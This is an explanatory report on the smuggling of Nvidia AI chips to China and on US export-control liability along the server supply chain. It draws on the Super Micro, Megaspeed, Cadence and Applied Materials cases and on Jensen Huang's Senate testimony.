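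Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. The group confirmed two of the matches, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, on physical Blackwell chips. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, notes that the group ruled out an AMD chip as an alternative for only one model. The matches shifted from one generation to the next at all four companies, which makes a coincidence less likely.

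The method can't establish where the chips were or who owned them. It identifies the hardware that created the initial weights, which probably also trained the model, but at the time a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwells abroad without a licence. US officials and press reports had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwells, without publishing technical evidence. As of early December 2026, DeepSeek appears not to have replied publicly to the finding. There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but much weaker public evidence that anyone smuggled them.

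There is more evidence about Moonshot. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. If the filings are accurate, the servers were very probably diverted. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### What scattered chips can do

During training, chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast links and in practice usually sit in the same place. A vendor who sells a few dozen chips a month supplies only a handful of servers, too few to train a leading model from scratch. Those servers are still useful for experiments, adapting existing models and answering users' questions, since separate servers can handle separate questions.

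But some reported orders are much bigger, at 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so one order of this size could be enough to train a similar model. The 2,400 H100s would fill 300 servers, and the chips alone would draw up to 1.7 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply. A company that wanted a much larger cluster would have to combine several such orders, or rent from someone who had.

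Lack of support makes this harder. Chips fail regularly in a cluster of thousands, and the owner of diverted ones can't easily ask the seller for repairs without revealing where they are, so the owner needs spare parts and capable engineers. Installation is easier than it might seem. The order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, so the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre, kept the chips there for some weeks, and then shipped them to China.

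Diverted chips are worth more for training AI models than for running them, because the H20, the legal alternative, was better suited to running them. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 but 6% of the capacity for running models. They assumed that H20s would run models much more efficiently than H100s, and Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s that year.

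### The effect on the gap

Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly the same amount at the time, but many Chinese organisations share the diverted chips.

The same quantity is much larger relative to China's own supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If a third of China's share came from diversion, the ratio without it would have been about 11 to 1. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. If the ratio were 21 to 1, diverting less than 5% of the American chips to China would lower it to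 10 to 1.

An American AI company that counted only legal chip sales and Chinese production would therefore have missed about a third of its Chinese rivals' domestic computing power at the end of 2025. The company would also be unwise to assume that these rivals train only on old chips. Its lead in computing power probably gives it little protection against a single strong Chinese model, since a few thousand chips may be enough to train one. The lead helps more with running many experiments at once and serving very large numbers of users.

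Smugglers also have to move more chips each year to maintain their share. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, three times Epoch AI's median estimate of all computing power diverted through 2025. Smugglers did keep pace for a while, as the diverted flow tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

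Chinese developers can keep using the chips they already have, but they can't plan a larger cluster around deliveries that may stop. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Legal supply has been unreliable too. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and Beijing then restricted imports.

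A developer who loses access to banned chips can use Chinese ones, but they are slower. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip had two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which slows engineers' work. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

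## Who in the supply chain is legally liable

At least six businesses may handle a server on its way to a data centre, and US law can hold any of them responsible if the server ends up in China without a licence. A company that exports a controlled server without the required licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Other companies that sold, stored, transported or financed the server are usually liable only if they knew about the violation, but knowledge has a broader meaning in law than in everyday use.

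### Penalties with and without intent

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the main penalties, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Companies and individuals face a fine of up to $1 million per criminal violation, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. A separate federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence, which can be much larger. Convicted defendants also forfeit the proceeds, the goods and any property they used in the crime.

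Civil penalties don't generally require intent. Under BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, acting without a required licence is itself a violation. The maximum civil penalty per violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $374,474 in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It hadn't risen that year because a lapse in government funding left officials without price data for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

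The fixed sum rarely matters for AI hardware, because twice the transaction's value exceeds it in any transaction above $187,237, and each server in the Lui indictment cost about $281,000.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay the maximum penalty for shipments that its trade specialists had thought were legal. The customer was SMIC, China's leading foundry, which BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2020. Organisations on that list need a licence to receive American goods. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company began building machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC. Its specialists reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, but that test comes from customs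 law and is not in the EAR.

BIS counted 54 completed shipments worth $118,450,150 and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. The penalty of $252,500,300 is twice that total. If only the fixed sum per violation had applied, at its current level, the maximum penalty for the 56 violations would have been about $21 million.

The mistake didn't excuse the company, and it probably doesn't explain the size of the penalty. BIS had warned Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence for these machines, and the next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS gives particular weight to recklessness, awareness and harm to national security when it decides whether a case is "egregious". That decision and whether the company reported itself determine the starting point for a settlement.

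Suppose an exporter ships ten servers worth $281,000 each in one unlicensed transaction. The transaction is worth $2.81 million, so the maximum for one violation is $5.62 million. The guidelines give these starting points:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to $1.405 million | Up to $2.81 million |
| Company did not disclose it | Up to $2.81 million | Up to $5.62 million |

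BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's cooperation, its past violations and the quality of its compliance programme. It can also charge several violations over one shipment. An exporter who misstates both the classification and the licence requirement on the export declaration commits three violations, counting the export itself. In early settlements BIS generally charges only the most serious one, so a company that fights the case takes a considerable risk.

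In practice BIS has a lot of discretion in setting penalties. Its largest, $300 million in April 2023, was against Seagate for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives without licences. That was about 27% of the value of the sales, whereas Applied Materials agreed to pay 200% of the value of the sales in its case.

For a company that depends on American hardware, a denial order can be worse than a fine. The order bars the company from transactions in goods subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying it with those goods or servicing the ones it has. BIS can issue a renewable temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. After a criminal conviction, a denial can last ten years and extend to related companies. BIS suspended a three-year denial order against Applied Materials on condition that the company paid its penalty on time and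 completed two audits.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR's definition of knowledge, quoted in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025), includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

In a hypothetical case, a Californian distributor receives an order for ten eight-chip H100 servers from a company in Nevada. The company was founded in 2024, wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder, and can't name the data centre that will run them. The distributor gets a signed promise that the servers will stay in the United States, ships them, and later learns that they went to China.

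The distributor made a domestic sale, so it didn't export anything itself. To penalise it for dealing in the servers, BIS would have to show that the distributor knew a violation was about to occur. The customer's age proves little, since many honest companies are new. The other two red flags are stronger evidence, because a forwarder won't run the servers and a real user should know where the servers will get their power. Together, the three make a fairly strong case that the distributor was aware of a high probability of diversion. The signed promise helps the distributor very little, because it came from the company under suspicion. A criminal case would be harder, since prosecutors would need evidence that the distributor acted wilfully, such as a message about China.

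The distributor could have asked for the data centre's address, then asked the data centre to confirm that it had agreed to host the servers and had enough power. If the answers made sense, the distributor could have shipped. Otherwise, BIS expects a company to ask it for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. If the distributor had itself exported the servers without a licence to a Chinese-owned buyer in Germany, it would have broken the rules whatever it knew.

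The main completed case about a seller's knowledge involves Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips. Cadence admitted selling to China's National University of Defense Technology under an alias, Central South CAD Center, after BIS put the university on the Entity List. According to Carlson, the address given for the alias was almost the same as that of the university's campus, and Cadence's technicians installed equipment there. Finance staff noticed that the customer had no online presence and that they could find no credit history for it.

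Carlson explains that the government can combine what different employees know, but can't establish corporate intent that way. Nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person trade compliance team knew all these facts. Cadence also obtained a letter of assurance from the customer in 2019, but the letter didn't protect the company.

But the case doesn't show what would happen to a merely careless company, because the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes deliberate concealment. A sales manager told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

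BIS (2025) valued the exports to the alias at about $45.3 million and imposed a civil penalty of $95 million on Cadence, which also covered other violations. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million, including about $45 million in forfeiture. The remaining $73 million or so is close to 80% of twice the exports' value, which fits the Justice Department's statement that it took 20% off the maximum fine. Each agency counted part of what Cadence paid the other toward its own penalty, so the net total was a little over $140 million.

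### What BIS told companies to look for

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated 13 May, lists eleven red flags for AI chips. Several concern who the customer is:

- it won't identify its parent company's headquarters
- it has little or no online presence
- its address is a home, a virtual office or close to that of a party on a US restricted list

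Others concern what will happen to the chips. The named recipient may be a forwarder or a retailer with no use for them, or the data centre may be unable to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. A cloud company may be unable to confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

Nearly every growing AI company fits one of two flags, so these are of little use to a seller. One covers any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other covers any customer that received some before then but significantly more afterwards. A cloud startup can therefore expect questions even if nothing is wrong, and can save time by having its lease, power contract and ownership records ready.

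BIS also recommended that sellers check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, tell it that the chips are subject to US rules, and obtain a certificate naming the end user. Sellers should also ask the data centre for written confirmation, preferably backed by a visit or an independent audit. BIS wants extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts could power about 14,000 H100s if the chips used all of it, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included.

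These are recommendations, so skipping one isn't automatically a violation. But a seller who ignores a listed red flag will now find it harder to argue that it was obscure.

### Goods that somebody has already diverted

An unlawful export also creates risks for people who had no part in it. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may buy, sell, store, use, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that somebody has violated, or is about to violate, the rules in connection with it. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* says the prohibition applies to people outside the United States too. A repair firm that learns a server was smuggled needs BIS authorisation before working on it.

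After freezing sales to the alias in 2020, Cadence agreed to transfer the alias's contracts, and technology it had already exported, to another company linked to the university. BIS counted that as two more violations.

The prohibition also affects Chinese-made chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that China's advanced chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, were probably designed or made in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as passing BIS's knowledge on to industry. A company that rents or finances Ascend chips can therefore no longer easily claim that it didn't know their origin. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* notes an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

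### Chip designers and foundries

A chip designer has to classify its products correctly and get licences for its own exports. If it lawfully sells chips to a server maker and someone else later diverts them, its liability usually depends on what it knew. It is also responsible for the performance figures it gives a foundry, because making a false statement to bring about an export is itself a violation.

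A foundry's risk is that a designer will misstate what a chip can do or who it is for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, although US rules had effectively barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Press reports traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered chips from TSMC. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, though BIS had made no public finding against it at that point. Under the twice-the-value formula, a penalty of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million, unless BIS charged several violations for each sale.

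Before BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, one of its main warning signs was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory stacked close to the processor. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a smaller piece of silicon and have a packaging company combine it with others.

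Under the new rule, foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or newer is a controlled data-centre chip. The corrected text from BIS gives three ways to rebut the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip's performance is below the limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
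- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process fits per square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a 200-square-millimetre piece of silicon has about 20 billion transistors. Two of these pieces in one package would have about 40 billion and exceed the present limit.

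Until 13 April 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries could count as authorised if it had no parent in an embargoed country and agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS. Since then, it has also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster.

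### From the server maker to the customer

The server maker has to classify the whole machine and find out where the buyer and its parent are headquartered. Finishing an American product abroad doesn't necessarily exempt it from US rules, as Applied Materials learned. A server maker that exports without a required licence is liable regardless of intent, but if it sells to a distributor in the same country, its liability is more likely to depend on what it knew.

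A distributor can ask customers buying for resale for the next customer's name and address, and ask those buying for stock how likely they are to send the goods abroad, as BIS suggests. A distributor who ignores contradictory answers risks the same civil penalties and denial orders as an exporter.

Freight forwarders can be liable for goods they don't own, because export-control rules cover transporting and forwarding. They should check whether the recipient plausibly needs the hardware and whether its description matches what they can see. A forwarder can also be liable for false statements in declarations it files. BIS can bar it from representing clients in licence applications and other business before the agency, and it could lose customers as a result.

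Lenders also risk liability because the rules cover financing. A bank that lends a cloud startup money to buy servers should know where the servers are and who uses them, partly to protect its collateral. If the startup defaults, the bank could need a licence to sell the servers abroad. If the bank knows they were diverted, it can't simply sell them to recover its money.

A data centre needs to confirm that the company bringing in servers has permission to use the site and enough power to run them. It can be liable for storing or servicing hardware it knows was diverted. A change of user or use within the same country can also count as a transfer that needs a licence. Since November 2026, large-scale rental to customers headquartered in China has brought further duties.

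The end customer has to tell the truth about who owns it, where the servers are and how they are used. Statements it makes to a seller to obtain an export remain in effect, and it must tell BIS if an important fact changes. A company that moves its servers abroad after promising to keep them in one place may therefore need a licence and have to correct what it said earlier. American courts can do little to a customer that stays in China, but BIS can add foreign companies to the Entity List, in some cases even if they haven't broken the rules.

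### Disclosure and mergers

A company that discovers a violation can report it to BIS and receive a lower penalty. Under the current procedure, as revised by BIS (2024), a company reporting a serious violation sends a short notice as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit a full account. A company gets no credit for voluntary disclosure if a US agency has already learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry.

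Disclosing a violation halves the starting point for a civil penalty, but it doesn't prevent prosecution. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the example of Exyte, an engineering company that disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million. Because BIS still fined Exyte after it came forward, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may prefer to resolve problems internally if BIS punishes disclosure more aggressively. Staying silent would be risky, because BIS treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

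Buying a company can mean taking on liability for its past exports. An administrative law judge accepted this in a case against the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich, which settled for $1.76 million in 2002. Under BIS's guidelines, if the buyer takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose the acquired firm's violations, BIS typically won't count them as part of the buyer's record when it settles other violations. BIS can still penalise the acquired firm's violations themselves.

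A buyer of a cloud startup should check the servers' serial numbers, invoices and licences before the deal closes, because General Prohibition Ten may stop it from using the servers if it later learns they were diverted.

### Whether it pays not to ask

Some critics say the knowledge standard rewards companies for not asking questions. A distributor that investigates a customer creates a record of what it knew, while a competitor that doesn't investigate has no such record and may also win the sale.

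Contrary to the complaint, deliberate ignorance does not protect a company, because the definition of knowledge covers wilful avoidance of facts. BIS's May 2025 guidance also says that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. The Californian distributor above gains no legal protection by declining to ask about the data centre, because it has already seen the three red flags. Ignorance is also no defence for a company that makes an unlicensed export itself.

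Companies that never collect much information about their customers may be harder to hold liable. If a distributor's order form asks only for a company name, an address and payment, and the customer gives an ordinary American office address, the distributor may have no suspicious facts to disregard. BIS would struggle to prove that it had avoided them on purpose. The penalty guidelines distinguish between a process designed to keep a company ignorant and one that had that effect but existed for legitimate reasons, and a simple order form could easily fall into the second group. The disclosure rules have a similar weakness, because a company can only decide to hide a violation that it has found.

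In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of "knowledge", which would have made it easier to hold careless sellers liable. The current definition still refers to awareness of a high probability that a violation will occur. The foundry rule deals with the problem more directly by requiring a foundry to treat a chip as controlled if it can't establish what the chip is. An equivalent rule for servers would presume that a sale needs a licence until the seller has identified the end user. That would catch more front companies but also slow many ordinary domestic sales.

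## How chipmakers and server makers check their customers

Chipmakers and server makers already have most of the tools they would need to follow a rule requiring them to identify the end user before every sale. They can screen a customer, ask about the end use, compare the order with the customer's data centre, inspect the hardware after delivery and refuse to repair it. Huang (2026) says in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are largely about how such checks can fail.

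### Before the sale

If a cloud company in Portugal asked an American server maker for 500 servers with eight H100s each, the order would be worth about $140 million at $281,000 per server, the price in the Lui indictment.

The server maker first compares the customer's name, address, directors and owners with US lists of restricted parties. It also has to trace the customer's ownership to the ultimate parent for the headquarters test. Software does the list check in seconds, and it's worth repeating before each delivery because lists and owners change. But screening works mainly against organisations that officials have already identified. A front company registered last month won't be on any list, and its registered owner may be standing in for someone else.

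The next step is to ask what the servers are for, which data centre will run them and who will rent them. The compliance team should also ask colleagues what they have noticed. Cadence's finance staff, for example, had noticed that the disguised Chinese university had no online presence.

Then the server maker can judge whether the order makes sense for this buyer. Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported $322 million worth of technology to Russia in 2024, much of it Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, according to trade data cited by The Economist. A drug company may well want some AI servers for research, so its line of business alone wouldn't have shown whether the orders were suspicious. The quantity would have been a better clue, if one seller could see all of it.

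The server maker can test an order more precisely by comparing the power the chips need with the power the customer has leased. The 4,000 chips in the Portuguese order can draw up to 2.8 megawatts, so the company can't run them all at full load if it has leased space with only two megawatts. If it claims to have five, the server maker can ask the data centre to confirm.

A buyer could get around this test fairly easily in two ways. It could show the same five-megawatt lease to two server makers and send one set of servers elsewhere, which only the data centre or a supplier to both server makers is likely to notice. Or it could say that the servers will wait in a warehouse until the building is ready. This is plausible because data centres do open late, but the seller can deliver in stages as the rooms open.

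### After delivery

An inspector can visit the site, count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the invoice. But a single scheduled visit is little evidence that the servers will still be there the following month. The broker with 2,400 H100s in Malaysia shipped them to China after Nvidia's inspection.

An inspection is also more likely to catch fakes if the inspector switches machines on. Suppose somebody has replaced 50 of the 500 servers in Portugal with empty cases carrying the right labels. An inspector who only counts machines and reads labels will miss all the fakes, while one who switches on 20 servers chosen at random has about a 12% chance of missing them all.

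The maker's last option is to refuse repairs, spare parts and technical support. US law already forbids a company from servicing hardware it knows was diverted. Repair requests also help the maker trace chips, because the serial number identifies the original sale and the return address suggests where the chip is now.

Losing official support makes a cluster more expensive to run, but it doesn't seem to deter many buyers. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, Engadget reported in *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

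### What a chipmaker can see

Nvidia's chips usually go through several sales before they reach the data centre that runs them. "Along the path there are sources of leakages," Huang told senators, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

The chipmaker knows how many chips it has shipped to each server maker. It may learn more about a large project if the buyer wants technical help or the order is big enough to prompt an inspection. But it doesn't automatically see the server maker's invoice, the bill of lading or the source of the payment. If the first owner resells the servers to a neighbour, the chipmaker may not find out until one breaks. Nvidia expected to sell more than six million AI chips in 2025, according to The Economist, so it could hardly have tracked each one manually.

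A server maker is closer to the buyer than a chipmaker is, but sees only its own orders. A distributor may know the buyer best but have the least money to spend on compliance.

Nvidia has the most leverage, because all these companies want its chips. It could require server makers to name the final customer before it supplies them, and compare the orders that different server makers report for the same building. That would catch the Portuguese company with one lease and two orders. Server makers might object to giving their customer lists to Nvidia, which also sells complete systems. Still, Nvidia has reportedly been moving in this direction. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) described stricter checks in July.

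Customer checks don't help much if the seller's own employees are working with the smuggler, because an employee who knows what the compliance team looks for can tell a buyer what to prepare. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). A court may reject the charges.

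### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York made a similar allegation against people much closer to the top of the company. They charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board, Steven Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro or Nvidia.

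Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought the servers as if for itself. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, the servers travelled through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, where others repackaged them and sent them on to China with false documents. The $2.5 billion covers purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

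At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for this case, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 10,000 eight-chip servers. If they all held H100s, the chips could draw up to 56 megawatts. The shipments from that spring would account for about 11 megawatts of that. A buyer who meant to run this hardware would have needed large power contracts and somewhere to put it, and a server maker could have asked for evidence of both.

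In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly stored in a warehouse. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and Sun helped set up "dummy" servers and made false statements to the officer, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Converge Digest reports that there were thousands of dummies.

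Surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another person using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummy servers, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, an article for the news site Startup Fortune. If so, checking the stickers against an invoice would not have revealed the swap. Servers in storage also use no power, so there are no electricity bills to check. Switching on even a few machines should have exposed the dummies.

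Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and was still denying the charges in October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive at the time of the charges (Fortune, 2026).

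Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Grand juries use subpoenas to demand evidence, including from companies that are only witnesses, so this one doesn't show that prosecutors plan to charge Super Micro.

Super Micro has said that it is not a defendant and that the indictment did not affect its operations. It ended Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. In August it dismissed several more employees after an internal investigation and said that senior management had known nothing about the illicit transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

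That last claim is a little awkward because Liaw was himself a senior vice president, in charge of business development, so Super Micro presumably means the rest of management. If both the company and the prosecutors are right, one executive and a few associates sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a single customer without other managers realising where the servers went. That would be a serious weakness in the company's checks even if nobody else broke the law. Fortune notes that Super Micro had also had trouble over export controls before this case.

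One remedy is to keep sales staff from handling the evidence about a customer. The compliance team can find the data centre's phone number independently, make the call and choose the inspector. It can also choose which servers the inspector will open, without telling the sales staff beforehand.

### The Megaspeed case

Nvidia may have reacted too slowly to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, which it already had reason to question. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 initially found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported.

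Huang testified on 3 December 2026 that he first learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia staff later visited Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as Huang put it in an exchange quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

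So at least five months passed between Huang learning of the investigation and Nvidia cutting the customer off. An investigation is a strong reason to pause large deliveries until somebody has counted the chips already delivered, though it doesn't prove diversion, and a company that dropped every customer under suspicion would drop some innocent ones. Any judgment of Nvidia's conduct depends a good deal on how many chips it supplied during those months, directly or through server makers.

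Nvidia says it later found nearly all the missing chips in warehouses, which raises the separate question of why a cloud company would store so many. Fifty thousand chips at $31,000 each would be worth about $1.5 billion. A cloud company earns nothing from chips in storage, and they lose value whenever Nvidia releases a better one. Construction delays could explain a large stock for a while, but Megaspeed should still have been able to say which building the chips were meant for and when it would have enough power to run them, which would be about 35 megawatts if they were H100s.

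Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a conflict of interest. He had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. CBS News reported that the relationship lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, so it overlapped with Nvidia's deliberations over what to do about Megaspeed. Jensen Huang testified that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and had no indication of a link to Chinese intelligence.

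Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed during the relationship, which is some evidence that the company did not protect the customer. But employees who review a customer need to know about a conflict of interest like this, so that someone other than the chief executive can decide.

### What Huang told the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for more than three hours. He said publicly for the first time that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, but he also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending them there. Both statements can be true if the chips are diverted after Nvidia's customers have sold them.

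Huang's defence on Megaspeed rested heavily on what he had believed. He wrote that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to buyers it thought were sending them on to China or planning to. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that Nvidia was now learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press, like everyone else. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Under the export rules, knowledge of a violation includes awareness that it is highly probable. Nvidia could therefore have sincerely doubted that Megaspeed was smuggling and still have known enough to be liable. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, made a similar point when she told Huang that she couldn't tell whether the problem was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

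Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further and accused Huang of lying to the public and investors. She pointed to his claim that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, when some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, and repeated that he had believed Megaspeed had not diverted anything.

When he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew about the government's investigation, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That makes his statement much too confident, though not necessarily a lie, since he may have thought the suspicions were unfounded. By the time he said in November 2026 that Nvidia had counted every chip, Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for well over a year.

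Some of Warren's other charges are harder to assess. Warren said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including to military companies, but did not name the model in that statement. Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20s in 2024, when it could sell them legally, so the figure may have little to do with smuggling. Warren also questioned whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access. Huang answered that the company had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That is a prediction about Beijing's choices, and officials can't use it to establish who would receive a particular shipment.

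Republicans were not much friendlier. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. Warren had repeated reports that his department muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed.

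### Nvidia's compliance changes

Nvidia had begun to reorganise before the hearing. On 17 November 2026, while Huang was briefly out of his job, Nvidia announced a board committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. The committee was to meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The existing compliance and national security teams were to report directly to the committee and to Colette Kress, the interim chief executive.

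On 30 November, with Huang back, Nvidia announced several new arrangements:

- A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board. Nvidia was considering outside candidates.
- A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a national security team that includes former government staff.
- Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for verifying the identity and location of its products.
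- Nvidia will continue to inspect hardware at customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia first planned for its chief compliance officer to report to a board committee, but the officer will now report directly to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026). The change matters because the officer will sometimes have to block a sale that Huang wants. The officer will also report to the board and so can bypass Huang, but may be reluctant to do so if Huang can dismiss them. A rule that only the board can appoint or remove the officer would make the post much stronger.

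The software requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but it would have missed several known routes, including the one through Hao Global, which was an American company. It would have covered the buyer in the Super Micro case only if that company counted as a cloud provider, and smugglers can avoid the requirement by setting up a different kind of business. Coverage is also small so far. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed imported and less than 2% of the six million Nvidia expected to sell in 2025 alone.

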